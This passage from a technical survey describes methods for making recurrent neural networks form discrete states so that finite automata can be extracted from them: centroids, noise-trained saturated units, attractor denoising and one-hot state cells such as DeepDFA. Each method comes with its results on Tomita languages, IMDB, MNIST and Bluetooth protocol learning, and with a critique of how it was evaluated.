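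Other work finds that plain LSTMs can count in the cell state. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019), an LSTM with a single hidden unit learned balanced brackets by counting up on each opening bracket and down on each closing one. Wang and Niepert cite *LSTMVis* (2016), which introduced a tool for plotting LSTM states, to support the idea that recurrent networks memorize mainly in the hidden state. But the bracket example in *LSTMVis* plots cell states, several of which follow the nesting level.

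*Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) suggests why a simpler hidden state might help. In its experiments on strings of a's followed by equally many b's, the hidden state reached its limits before the network finished counting. It then carried little information about the count but kept the gates steady, which made updates to the cell state more consistent. Centroids could have a similar effect, since a hidden state that takes the same few values throughout a string gives the gates nearly the same input each time. But the hidden state was not perfectly constant in the bracket networks. In one with five centroids, the top centroid received an average weight of 0.83 and the next 0.16. The balance between the two can vary continuously, so it could still carry some information about the count.

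### Reviews, digits and Wikipedia

For tasks without a known automaton, the comparison covers only accuracy. The IMDB task is to label film reviews as positive or negative, with 25,000 reviews each for training and testing. In pixel-by-pixel MNIST, the network reads the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit one at a time. The Wikipedia task is to predict the next word, with a training set of 22.5 million words. Its score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model would be choosing among, so lower is better.

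| Network | IMDB error | MNIST error | Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 10.1% | 2.3% | 85.2 |
| With peepholes | 10.3% | 1.5% | 86.9 |
| With centroids | 9.4% | 1.4% | 82.7 |
| With both | 9.2% | 0.8% | 81.3 |
| Number of centroids | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Adding centroids improved all three scores, with or without peepholes. The combined network made about 275 fewer errors than the LSTM with peepholes on the IMDB test set and 70 fewer on MNIST. Wang and Niepert tuned the settings to suit the ordinary networks, which gave those networks an advantage. But the preprint lists no validation set for IMDB or MNIST, and they tried several numbers of centroids. With 50 centroids instead of the numbers in the table, the combined network's error was 9.8% on IMDB and 1.4% on MNIST. Choosing the best number may therefore account for some of the gain.

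The Wikipedia result provides little evidence about discrete states, because the hidden state has 300 coordinates and mixtures of 1,000 centroids can fill a 300-dimensional region. The constraint is much stronger on IMDB, where ten centroids confine a vector of 256 coordinates to a region of at most nine dimensions, though the soft state can still vary continuously.

Centroids increased training time modestly. In a separate test, the networks trained on only ten words from each review. An epoch took 400 seconds for the plain LSTM and 429 with centroids, an increase of 7%. With peepholes, centroids raised the time from 410 to 466 seconds, or 14%. The network with both peepholes and centroids had the lowest error on longer sequences of 200 words, at 26.2%, compared with 33.2% for the plain LSTM and 30.1% for the one with only peepholes.

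Another test required networks to reproduce ten symbols after a long gap. With a gap of 100 steps, both the plain LSTM and the combined network did better than a memoryless strategy, and the combined network learned faster. With a gap of 500 steps, the plain LSTM struggled to beat that strategy, while the combined network beat it by some margin. The test did not include a comparison with peepholes alone.

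### Scores with nearly discrete states

All the results above use soft states at a temperature of 1. Neither the conference paper nor the journal version reports these networks' accuracy after hardening. The nearest evidence is in the journal version, which also trains the combined network with its near-zero-temperature and Gumbel-softmax variants.

| Peephole LSTM | IMDB error | MNIST error |
|---|---|---|
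| No centroids | 10.3% | 1.5% |
| Soft states | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| Near-zero temperature | 11.1% | 4.1% |
| Gumbel-softmax | 11.0% | 6.7% |

The nearly discrete networks do worse than the ordinary LSTM on both tasks. On MNIST, the network with a near-zero temperature makes five times as many errors as the soft version. The advantage of centroids on these tasks therefore depends on keeping the states soft. The nearly discrete networks were trained that way from the start, so their scores may differ from those of a soft network made discrete after training.

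The follow-up by Wang and colleagues, which added Gumbel noise, also had higher error than a plain LSTM, even though it averaged the centroids. On IMDB, the error rose from 10.42% to 10.95% with two centroids and 11.16% with ten. On heartbeat recordings, it rose from 1.40% to about 2.1%. But the network's confidence became more reliable in some settings. With two centroids on IMDB, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 3.64 percentage points to 0.89, but with ten it was still 3.38.

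A state-regularized GRU would suit extraction better because it has no cell state, but its error on MNIST was 13.6%, and a state-regularized Elman network's was 31.9%. Neither converged in the number of epochs used to train the LSTMs. The journal version cites these results as evidence that the cell state is important. It doesn't report results for ordinary GRU or Elman networks trained in the same way, so it's unknown how much of the error is due to the centroids.

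### Reading centroids as words

Wang and Niepert also use the centroids to explain predictions. For each word in the IMDB test reviews, they average the weight that each centroid receives just after the network reads it, and list the words with the highest averages. They decide whether a centroid is positive or negative separately, by passing its vector through the network's trained classifier. Four of the ten centroids in one network illustrate the range:

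| Centroid | Top words | Average weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | worst, bad, pointless, boring, poorly | 1.0 |
| 8 | 10, best, loved, 8, highly | 0.99 |
| 5 | not, never, might, at, had | 0.96–1.0 |
| 6 | against, david, to, saying, wave | 0.35–0.40 |

Centroids 3 and 8 have a clear meaning. The classifier's label doesn't depend on the word list, so its agreement with the words is evidence that these centroids represent negative and positive sentiment. Centroid 5 may relate to negation, but "at" and "had" don't fit. Centroid 6 has no obvious theme, and according to the journal version, only a limited number of centroids are meaningful. Rare words can also rank highly because of a few occurrences, which may be why "italian" and "college" appear near the top of the lists for another network.

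An average weight of 1.0 for "worst" means that the network goes to centroid 3 almost every time it reads that word, whatever came before. Even clear cases like this one show only that the centroid identifies the kind of word the network has just read, not that it summarizes the review so far. The network must keep its running verdict at least partly in the cell state. Highlighting words by their centroid weights can therefore show which words the network treats as negative, but not how much each one affected the final prediction. Testing that would require changing the centroid partway through a review and checking whether the prediction changed, which these experiments did not do.

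## Noise during training: two-valued neurons and attractor networks

The methods described so far fix the form of the discrete states before training, either as two values per unit or as a set number of centroids. Two later methods do not, and instead use noise to make training favor hidden states that survive small disturbances. Christian Oliva and Luis Lago-Fernández add random numbers inside the activation function, which drives units to the ends of their range. Michael Mozer, Denis Kazakov and Robert Lindsey train a second network to remove noise from the hidden state at every step.

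### Noise inside the activation function

Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2019), in *On the Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks as Finite State Machines*, combined noise with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute size of every weight to the loss. The update in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (Oliva and Lago-Fernández, 2020) is that of an Elman network with one extra term:

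$$h_t = \tanh\big(Vh_{t-1} + Wx_t + b + h_{t-1}\odot \xi_t\big).$$

The vector $\xi_t$ holds a fresh random number for each unit, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and, in most experiments, standard deviation 1.

The effect of this noise depends on the pre-activation, the sum inside the tanh. In a simple example, a unit's previous activation was 1, so the noise arrives at full strength, and the random number is −1, 0 or 1.

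| Pre-activation | Output with noise −1 | Output without noise | Output with noise +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.762 | 0 | 0.762 |
| 3 | 0.964 | 0.995 | 0.999 |

The same noise spreads the output over a range of 1.52 at pre-activation 0 but only 0.035 at pre-activation 3, where the tanh is almost flat. When the network's accuracy depends on a reliable value from this unit, training can therefore lower the error by moving the pre-activation away from 0 in either direction. In Oliva and Lago-Fernández's plots of two typical units, the activations fill the whole range from −1 to 1 without noise and lie only at the two ends with noise.

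The L1 penalty turns off units that are not needed for the task. Its gradient has the same size for small and large weights, so training shrinks a weight to zero unless doing so would increase the error by more than it reduces the penalty. A unit whose weights have shrunk to zero stays close to 0.

Ordinary additive noise would work against the penalty, since a silent unit has a pre-activation near 0, where noise changes the output most. Multiplying the noise by the previous activation avoids this because a unit that was at 0 on the previous step receives no noise. But active units still can't reliably use 0 as a third value, because a unit that moves from 1 to 0 gets the full noise on that step and its output could easily land at −0.7 or 0.7.

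Too large a penalty can silence so many units that learning stops. The 2019 paper uses a "shocking" mechanism to reactivate silent units. In some of the 2020 experiments, raising the noise gradually from zero gave better results.

### Automata from saturated units

The networks in the 2020 paper had 20 hidden units. The nine languages were the seven Tomita languages, parity, and BxA, whose strings start with b and end with a. The training strings formed a continuous stream, separated by $ signs, and the network had to accept or reject after every symbol. Oliva and Lago-Fernández also trained networks to add two numbers in base 2 or base 4, one digit at a time from the least significant digit.

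For every problem, Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained the networks until they reached 100% accuracy on the training and validation data, which usually took no more than 500 epochs. They do not report how many runs failed.

On Tomita 3, four of the 20 units stayed active. Four two-valued units allow 16 vectors, and eight of these appeared while the network read 100,000 validation symbols. Each of the eight clusters led to a single cluster on each symbol, so the transition table had no conflicts. Minimization reduced the eight states to five, the number in the smallest DFA for the language. The other problems also gave correct automata. The experimenters did not have to choose the number of clusters, but they still had to set the strengths of the noise and the penalty by hand.

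On base-4 addition, six units stayed active and formed 14 clusters. Only one of the six had substantial weights leading back into the hidden layer, so it must have held the carry, which is the only information addition requires from earlier digits. The other five served only to produce the current digit.

Base-4 addition needs fewer than fourteen states. These networks correspond to Moore machines, automata in which each state determines the output. A Moore machine for this task needs eight states, one for each combination of the four digits and two carries. In a Mealy machine the output depends on the transition, so two states are enough, one for each carry. *Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) uses a design that reduces to a Mealy machine, so the resulting automata are smaller.

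### The million-symbol test

A tanh unit never reaches exactly 1 or −1, so the states within a cluster differ slightly, and they could still drift even if a validation set shows no conflicts. To test for this, Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained 20 networks for each problem and ran each network on 100 strings of a million symbols. The training strings had at most about 100 symbols.

In the plots for Tomita 3 and BxA, the noise-trained networks stayed at 100% accuracy throughout, while an LSTM began to fail after about 300,000 symbols on Tomita 3 and much earlier on BxA. The plots don't include an Elman network trained without noise, so they can't separate the effect of the noise from that of the architecture.

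The test is also easier than its length suggests. A string can no longer belong to Tomita 3 once it contains an odd run of a's, then an odd run of b's, then another a. If the symbols are random, each pair of runs has a 4 in 9 chance of causing this, so about 95% of strings are ruled out within five pairs, or 20 symbols on average. The correct answer would then be "reject" for nearly all of the million symbols. BxA requires the network to remember only one bit, the first symbol. Parity would have been a harder test because its state changes with every a, but the paper does not plot long-string results for it.

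In a second test, which covers more of the automaton, Oliva and Lago-Fernández started a network in each of its clusters, added Gaussian noise to the state, and fed it every possible string of five symbols. For Tomita 3, eight clusters and 243 strings give 1,944 combinations. The states returned almost exactly to the expected cluster centers within a few symbols, even when the noise had pushed some units outside the range from −1 to 1.

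### From tested to proved

Both tests sample the network's behavior, so they make its stability likely without proving it. A proof would have to show that every point near a cluster moves to a point near the next cluster, as in the interval check for DOLCE. Saturated units make this simple. Suppose that:

- every active unit is within 0.01 of 1 or −1;
- the recurrent weights into each unit have absolute values that add up to no more than 10;
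- starting from the exact vectors of 1s and −1s, every pre-activation is at least 3 in absolute value.

The displacement can change a pre-activation by at most $0.01 \times 10 = 0.1$, which leaves its magnitude at 2.9 or more. Since $\tanh(2.9) = 0.994$, every unit ends up within 0.006 of 1 or −1, closer than the 0.01 it started with, so the displacement cannot build up. For the Tomita 3 network, with its silent units folded into the biases, checking the third condition takes 96 sums, one for each combination of eight vectors, three symbols and four units. Oliva and Lago-Fernández do not report such a check.

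If the check succeeded and the output layer passed a similar one, replacing each active tanh with a step from −1 to 1 would not change which strings the network accepts, and the resulting network would meet all three conditions for exact extraction. Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, gets the same kind of network by multiplying all the weights by a factor that grows without limit. Each tanh unit then approaches −1 or 1, so in the limit $k$ units have at most $2^k$ joint values, and Elman networks recognize exactly the regular languages.

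The 2020 paper doesn't specify whether the noise was on during the tests. With noise on, the next state is random, which breaks the third condition for exact extraction. A fully active unit with a pre-activation of 3 changes sign whenever its random number falls below −3. This happens with probability 0.00135 per step, or about 1,350 errors in a million symbols. At a pre-activation of 6, the probability is about one in a billion. The perfect scores therefore suggest that the noise was off or that the pre-activations were well above 3.

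Even very large pre-activations would only delay the errors. Maass and Sontag proved that a network with permanent Gaussian noise cannot recognize the language of all strings that begin with 0. Recognizing this language requires storing the first symbol indefinitely, and Gaussian noise will eventually be large enough to erase any stored symbol. Recognizing BxA also requires storing information indefinitely.

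Switching the noise off after training can also hurt performance. Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026), in *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, found that networks trained with enough noise inside the activation function often perform best when the noise stays on at roughly the training level. Near saturation, the activation function suppresses noise in one direction more than in the other, which shifts the average output. In the example above, a unit at pre-activation 3 outputs about 0.97 on average with noise and always 0.995 without it. Training adjusts the other weights to the shifted average, so removing the noise introduces a systematic error.

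Their tasks required precise numerical outputs, such as the value of a sine function or a position in a room. A shift of 0.02 matters much less in a two-valued code, whose values are 2 apart. The experiments also support Oliva and Lago-Fernández's explanation of saturation. Eckstein and Srinivasan trained single tanh neurons to hold a set value against noise from both sources. The values that a neuron held best tended to lie near saturation when most of the noise was inside the activation function, but lay well away from saturation when most of it was outside.

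### A second network that cleans the hidden state

Mozer and colleagues do not rely on saturation. Their state-denoised network computes a hidden state $h$ as usual, then passes it to an attractor network, a second recurrent network that runs for several rounds before the next symbol arrives. In its basic form, round $k$ computes

$$a_k = \tanh\big(U a_{k-1} + c\big), \qquad a_0 = 0,$$

where $c$ is a linear transformation of $h$ plus a bias. After the last round, an output layer converts $a_k$ into a cleaned hidden state, which the main network uses for its next update.

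The attractor network needs to settle. A theorem that Koiran published in 1994 guarantees that it converges to a fixed point or to a cycle between two states if three conditions hold. The weights must be symmetric, so that unit $i$ affects unit $j$ as strongly as $j$ affects $i$. No unit may inhibit itself. The activation function must be bounded, continuous and increasing, as tanh is. When Mozer and colleagues tested attractor networks in isolation, convergence typically took fewer than five rounds.

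A single unit with $U = 2$ shows how the cleaning works. If $c = 0.1$, its successive values are 0.10, 0.29, 0.59, 0.86 and 0.95, and it settles at 0.966. If $c = 0.3$, it settles at 0.978, and if $c = -0.1$, at −0.966. The two positive inputs therefore end up 0.012 apart instead of 0.2, while 0.1 and −0.1 end up nearly 2 apart. The result still varies slightly with $c$, because $c$ enters every round, so the attractor network compresses each group of hidden states without reducing it to a single point.

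### Alternating the two losses

The attractor network learns to denoise by reconstructing hidden states from corrupted copies. If $\tilde h$ is a noisy copy of a recorded state $h$ and $y$ is the attractor network's output for $\tilde h$, the denoising loss is the average of

$$\frac{\|y - h\|^2}{\|\tilde h - h\|^2}.$$

A value of 0 means that the network removed all the noise, and a value of 1 or more means that it removed none. For each batch of training strings, Mozer and colleagues repeat the following steps:

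1. Take one gradient step on the task loss, changing the weights of both networks.
2. Run the training strings again and record the hidden state at every step.
3. Add noise to the recorded states and take one gradient step on the denoising loss, changing only the attractor network's weights.
4. If necessary, repeat step 3 until the denoising loss falls below 1.

Parity was an exception, since there the attractor network learned from the denoising loss alone.

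This procedure has no setting for the number of states. The number that merge depends on the strength of the noise. When two recorded states are much closer together than the typical size of the noise, a noisy copy could have come from either, so the attractor network's output with the smallest expected error is an average of the two. DOLCE's soft state is the same kind of average, with learned centroids in place of recorded states. On parity, too little noise left the hidden states almost unchanged, while too much merged states that had to stay separate for the task.

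### Results with the state-denoised network

Mozer and colleagues compared the full method with an ordinary recurrent network and, on all but one of the tasks, with a network that had the same attractor design but was trained only on the task loss. The second comparison separates the effect of denoising from that of the extra units.

| Task | State-denoised network compared with the ordinary one |
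|---|---|
| Parity of 10 bits | more accurate on new strings and on strings with added noise |
| Majority, 11 to 35 bits | more accurate on short new strings and long noisy ones; no gain on long new strings |
| Reber grammar, a seven-symbol regular language | more accurate for every size of training set |
| Symmetry of two five-letter halves | up to 70% fewer errors |
| Part-of-speech tagging | large gain with small training sets |

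On the Reber grammar, the network with attractors but no denoising loss did worse than the ordinary network, so adding attractors doesn't by itself explain the gains. The part-of-speech tagging experiments didn't include this comparison, and each of their results comes from four runs, compared with a hundred for parity, majority and the Reber grammar.

Denoising did not help on long majority strings, which fits the idea that it merges states. A network for majority must distinguish about twice as many states as the string has symbols, so merging any of them could lose the exact count. Mozer and colleagues chose the task because they were unsure whether restricting the set of states would help.

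The parity experiment also measured how concentrated the hidden states were. Mozer and colleagues divided the range of each of the ten hidden units into eight equal intervals, counted how often the hidden state fell into each resulting box, and computed the entropy. With tanh units, the entropy was 3.70 (standard error 0.06) for the state-denoised network and 4.03 (standard error 0.05) for the ordinary one.

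The difference is real but modest. These values correspond to about 13 and 16 equally common boxes if the entropy is in bits, or about 40 and 56 if it was computed with natural logarithms. Either way, both counts exceed the two states of the DFA for parity. Part of this gap may come from the measurement, since one cluster that crosses the edge of an interval counts as two boxes. Also, all the strings had exactly ten symbols, so a network could solve the task with different states at different positions.

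Mozer and colleagues did not extract an automaton from any of these networks. Two of the three conditions for exact extraction hold, since only the cleaned hidden state passes between steps and the network is deterministic after training. The third fails because the cleaned state can take infinitely many values. Extraction would therefore need clustering after training. This might produce fewer conflicts than in an ordinary network, but nobody has measured this.

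### Why noise favors stable states

Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out what noise in the hidden state does to the training objective. They treat the network as a continuous process that a computer follows in small time steps. For a single hidden unit with constant noise of strength $\varepsilon$, and leaving out a term that is negligible for small time steps, their main theorem reduces to

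$$\text{average loss with noise} \approx \ell + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\ell'' \sum_{m} \delta\,\Phi_m^2.$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss without noise, $\ell''$ its curvature, and $\delta$ the length of a time step. $\Phi_m$ is the factor by which a small displacement at step $m$ has grown or shrunk by the end of the sequence. Training with noise is therefore roughly the same as training without noise and adding a penalty to the loss for every displacement that persists to the end.

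The penalty depends strongly on whether displacements grow. If each step multiplies a displacement by the same factor, the sum of $\Phi_m^2$ over 20 steps is 211 for a factor of 1.1, 5.2 for 0.9 and 1.01 for 0.1. In a tanh network, this factor includes the slope of the tanh, which is 1 at a pre-activation of 0 and 0.01 at 3. Saturation is therefore one effective way to reduce the penalty.

The penalty alone would not produce an automaton, since a network that immediately forgot everything would also have small factors. The task loss prevents this by keeping apart states that require different verdicts later. Clusters form because displacements shrink within each group while the groups stay separate. However, the theorem holds only for weak noise, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 inside a tanh is not weak. Lim and colleagues also warn that noise could reduce a network's capacity for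 long-term memory.

Lim and colleagues also prove a theorem about noise whose strength depends on the hidden state, as it does in Oliva and Lago-Fernández's update. Such noise can stabilize an otherwise unstable network. In the simplest case, a displacement that grows at rate $r$ without noise grows at rate $r - s^2/2$ with noise of strength $s$. With $r = 0.1$ and $s = 0.5$, the rate is −0.025, so the displacement shrinks. The noise has this effect only while it is on, and Lim and colleagues switch it off after training.

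In their experiments, training with noise made networks more robust with almost no loss of accuracy. On handwritten digits read one pixel at a time, accuracy was 99.1% for the network trained with noise and 99.2% for the same design trained without it. When strong random noise corrupted the test images, accuracy was 73.5% for the network trained with noise and 47.1% for the other. The researchers did not look for discrete states.

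### Noise changes what a network learns

Noise also limits what a network can compute. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, concluded that a recurrent network with noise in its state can compute only what a finite-state machine can. The original proof contained an error, which he addressed in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that even arbitrarily small noise reduces the power of analog computation to that of finite automata.

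Merrill tested whether this affects what gradient descent finds. He trained networks with two hidden units to predict the next symbol in strings made of a run of a's, an equally long run of b's and a final c. To predict the c only where it occurs, a network has to count. The training strings had runs of 5 to 1,000 symbols, and the test strings had runs of 2,000 to 2,200. In the noisy versions, he added random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the memory at each step.

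| Network | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Elman | 100.0% | 49.9% |
| GRU | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| LSTM | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Without noise, the Elman network and the GRU learned to count by using small differences between real numbers. With noise, they could no longer do this. The LSTM can still count because it uses whole steps in its cell state, which are large compared with the noise. Besides making solutions easier to read, noise therefore ruled out one that the Elman network and the GRU otherwise learned.

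The other terms in the loss also determine whether discrete states appear. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) trained tanh networks to report after a delay whether an earlier signal had been 1 or −1. The networks stored the two signals in two stable fixed points when the loss mainly penalized large weights. A strong enough penalty on activity made the fixed points disappear. The signal then passed through a sequence of temporary patterns that reached the output at the right moment, and the networks became more sensitive to noise.

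Qian and Pehlevan proved that this trade-off is unavoidable for linear networks. The total activity multiplied by the sensitivity to noise is at least the square of the delay, so a network at this limit can halve its activity only by doubling its sensitivity. Oliva and Lago-Fernández's networks are at the high-activity extreme. Their training penalizes weights but not activity, and their active units stay near 1 or −1 at every step. In Qian and Pehlevan's model of a mouse motor task, only networks trained with noise held a choice through an unexpectedly long delay.

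States can also be too stable, because the next input must still be able to change them. *Random matrix theory of sparse neuronal networks with heterogeneous timescales* (2025) studies trained networks that receive noise and store a sequence of two binary signals by jumping between discrete attractors. Memory in these networks is reliable only if the attractors are just barely stable, so that they last through the delay but the next signal can still dislodge them. Deep saturation makes such jumps harder. Moving a unit from a pre-activation of 3 to −3 takes a change of 6, which requires large weights, and each of these adds to the L1 penalty.

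## Networks in which each state unit stands for one automaton state

In the networks described so far, a discrete state is a pattern across several hidden units, and building the automaton means finding out which patterns occur. Two newer methods give each automaton state its own unit. The vector passed between steps then contains one nonnegative number per state, and the numbers add up to 1. Training pushes this vector towards a one-hot vector that marks the current state.

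Both methods are forms of automata learning, the task of finding a small automaton that reproduces a set of examples. Deciding whether any automaton with at most $k$ states fits the examples is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The usual algorithms are combinatorial. State-merging algorithms start from a large automaton and merge states that behave alike, while others translate the problem into a logical formula and use a SAT solver to search for values that make it true.

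### A recurrent cell with a state vector

In *Learning minimal automata with recurrent neural networks*, Aichernig, König and colleagues (2024) learn Mealy machines, which produce an output on every transition. They train on traces, which list the output after each input. For a regular language, the output after each symbol is "accept" or "reject".

Their cell computes

$$u_t = g(Wx_t + Vs_{t-1} + b), \qquad \hat y_t = \text{softmax}(W_y u_t + b_y), \qquad s_t = \text{softmax}(W_s u_t + b_s),$$

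where $g$ is a ReLU or a tanh. The intermediate layer $u_t$ has 256 units in the experiments. It predicts both the output and the next state, and the cell then discards it. Only $s_t$ passes to the next step, so $s_t$ is the hidden state.

The cell passes on the soft vector during training, but during extraction it uses a "hardmax", which sets the largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0.

### The penalty for uncertain states

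The training objective adds a penalty for spreading $s_t$ over several units. The penalty is the cross-entropy between $s_t$ and its own hardened version, which simplifies to

$$R_t = -\ln \max_i s_{t,i}.$$

With four units, the penalty is 1.39 for an even spread, 0.51 for the vector (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0), and 0.02 for a vector with 0.98 on one unit. For (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0), the slopes of the penalty with respect to the scores before the softmax are −0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Gradient descent therefore raises the highest score and lowers the second and third, whether or not the highest-scoring unit is the right one.

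The penalty has little influence while the network still makes mistakes. Aichernig and colleagues multiply it by 0.001 for the Tomita languages, so even a uniform spread over 500 units adds only 0.006 to the loss at that step, compared with 0.69 for guessing between two outputs.

Unlike DOLCE's entropy penalty, the penalty used by Aichernig and colleagues does not directly reward using fewer states, because a network that used 50 units with complete certainty would have a penalty of zero. They nevertheless write that it encourages the network to use as few states as possible, and their trained networks did use few units. On Tomita 2, with 390 units available, all ten networks used four, and minimization reduced the four states to three.

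### Searching for the minimal automaton

Training stops when the hardened network predicts every output in the training data correctly, so hardening cannot reduce accuracy on those data. DOLCE and the state-regularized GRU do not guarantee this.

The hardened network also meets all three conditions for exact extraction. It has one possible state vector per unit, it carries nothing else between steps, and its update is deterministic. However, Aichernig and colleagues record only the transitions that occur in the training traces, so the automaton can be incomplete. Enumeration would fill in the missing transitions from the network's behavior, although no training example would support them.

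The number of states is normally unknown, so the method searches for it:

1. Merge the shared beginnings of the traces into a tree. The number of nodes is always enough states to reproduce the data.
2. Train a network with that many state units, making up to ten attempts to fit the data perfectly.
3. Extract the automaton and minimize it.
4. If it is smaller than the best automaton so far, return to step 2 with its number of states as the new number of units.
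5. Stop when a round finds nothing smaller.

The example is a server that answers pings once a connection is open. Three short traces give a tree with nine nodes, while the smallest machine for the server has two states.

The search usually took two or three rounds. The resulting automaton may not be minimal, since the last round could have missed a smaller one. A SAT solver can prove minimality by showing that no automaton with one state fewer fits the data. Aichernig and colleagues offer a slower "exhaustive" version of the search, which always makes all ten attempts in a round and keeps the smallest result.

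### Results on the Tomita languages

They ran the full search ten times per language on random traces and ten times on data from L\*, a standard algorithm that learns an automaton by choosing inputs and observing the outputs. Training ran for at most 100 epochs.

| Language | Random traces | Average starting units | Successful searches | Average time | Successes on L\* data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
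| 1 | 10 | 44 | 10 of 10 | 4 s | 10 of 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 227 | 10 of 10 | 45 s | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 500 | 740 | 10 of 10 | 43 min | 9 of 10 |
| 4 | 50 | 135 | 8 of 10 | 5 min | 8 of 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 135 | 10 of 10 | 5 min | 1 of 10 |
| 6 | 20 | 70 | 10 of 10 | 24 s | 10 of 10 |
| 7 | 50 | 135 | 8 of 10 | 4 min | 6 of 10 |

Every successful search returned the correct minimal automaton, including on languages 5 and 6, where the state-regularized GRU failed. The average times exclude failed searches. Doubling the limit to 200 epochs raised the number of successful searches on L\* data to 8 of 10 for language 5 and 10 of 10 for language 7.

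The small numbers of traces are slightly misleading because each trace has a label after every symbol. The ten traces for language 1 contain about 60 labels, whereas Wang and Niepert's GRU received one label per string.

### Results on Bluetooth devices

The practical test was to learn how each of three Bluetooth Low Energy chips responds to ten kinds of message as a connection opens and closes. L\* had already learned a machine for each chip, and these machines served as the correct answers. The random traces also came from these machines instead of the physical devices, so they contained no communication errors.

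| Chip | States | Training traces | Correct searches | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYBLE-416045-02 | 3 | 272 from L\* | 10 of 10 | 1.5 min |
| CYBLE-416045-02 | 3 | 100 random | 6 of 10 | 25 min |
| CC2650 | 5 | 473 from L\* | 1 of 10 | 57 min |
| CC2650 | 5 | 1,000 random | 7 of 10 | 13 h |
| nRF52832 | 5 | 447 from L\* | 10 of 10 | 6 min |
| nRF52832 | 5 | 1,500 random | 10 of 10 | 4 h |

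Of the 16 unsuccessful searches, ten returned a machine with too many states, four returned one with the right number of states but some wrong transitions, and two did not settle on an automaton. A user who did not know the correct automaton would notice only the last two failures, because the other 14 machines reproduced all the training data.

Nine of the oversized machines came from the L\* data for the CC2650 and had six or seven states, although five are enough. The exhaustive search found the correct machine in seven of ten attempts on the same data, but the average time rose to 3 hours 41 minutes.

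Much of the running time comes from the size of the first network. The random traces for the nRF52832 produce a tree with about 14,000 nodes, so the first network has about 14,000 units, although the machine has only five states. Starting one of these searches with 100 units instead cut its time from three hours to 11 minutes.

Aichernig and colleagues also ran RPNI, a classic state-merging algorithm, on the same random datasets. They measured how many transitions the learned and correct machines had in common, as a share of all the transitions in either. RPNI scored 49%, 71% and 85% on the three chips, compared with 95%, 96% and 100% for the networks. RPNI's average running time was at most about 0.2 seconds.

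The comparison favors the networks. Their scores leave out searches that did not converge. The researchers also chose the size of each random dataset by adding traces until a network learned the correct machine, retuning the network's settings at each size. The datasets therefore have just enough traces for the networks, and RPNI might have done as well with a few more.

### DeepDFA: weights as a transition table

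Umili and Capobianco (2024), in *DeepDFA*, remove the intermediate layer as well. Their network has one square matrix $T[x]$ for each input symbol $x$. Row $i$ of that matrix contains the probabilities of moving from state $i$ to each possible next state. The hidden state is a row vector of probabilities that starts at $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$, and each step multiplies it by the matrix for the current symbol:

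$$h_t = h_{t-1}\,T[x_t], \qquad y = h_L v.$$

The vector $v$ contains each state's probability of accepting, and $y$ is the acceptance probability after the last symbol, at step $L$. This is how a probabilistic automaton computes its acceptance probability.

Gradient descent cannot adjust the probabilities freely, because each row has to add up to 1. It adjusts unrestricted scores $\theta$ and $\phi$ instead, and the network converts them into probabilities:

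$$T[x]_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\theta_{xij}/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\theta_{xik}/\tau)}, \qquad v_i = \text{sigmoid}(\phi_i/\tau).$$

As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, every row becomes one-hot and every entry of $v$ becomes 0 or 1. The matrices then form the transition table of a DFA.

The update is that of the second-order network of the early 1990s, with the sigmoid removed and the weights restricted to probabilities. The softmax applies to the weights, which stay the same throughout a string, whereas the state-regularized GRU uses a softmax to compare a vector with the centroids at every step.

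### Parity in two steps

For parity, let the states be "even" and "odd", in that order, with "even" as the start. Suppose that training has given the correct next state a lead of 2.2 in both rows for "even" and 1.4 in both rows for "odd". At $\tau = 1$ the matrices are

$$T[0] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T[1] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.9 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

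On the string 10, the first step gives

$$(1, 0)\,T[1] = (0.1,\ 0.9),$$

and the second gives

$$(0.1,\ 0.9)\,T[0] = (0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2,\ \ 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8) = (0.27,\ 0.73).$$

The correct state is "odd", and its probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.73 in one step. With hard matrices, the same calculation is

$$(1, 0)\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = (0, 1), \qquad (0, 1)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = (0, 1).$$

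The result would be just as definite after a million symbols. The next table shows how temperature affects the result for this string when the scores stay the same.

| Temperature | Probability of "odd" after 1 | Probability of "odd" after 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | almost 1 | 0.999999 |

The DFA can be read from the weights without any test strings. For each state and symbol, the next state is the one with the largest entry in the matching row, and a state accepts if its entry in $v$ is above one half. The next step is to minimize the DFA, but in this example it is already the two-state DFA for parity.

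### What makes the matrices hard

The temperature starts at 1, and Umili and Capobianco multiply it by 0.999 after each epoch. Training lasts at most 200 epochs, so the temperature falls only to about 0.82. Reaching the stated minimum of 0.00001 would take about 11,500 epochs. Most of the hardening during training must therefore come from growing differences between the scores.

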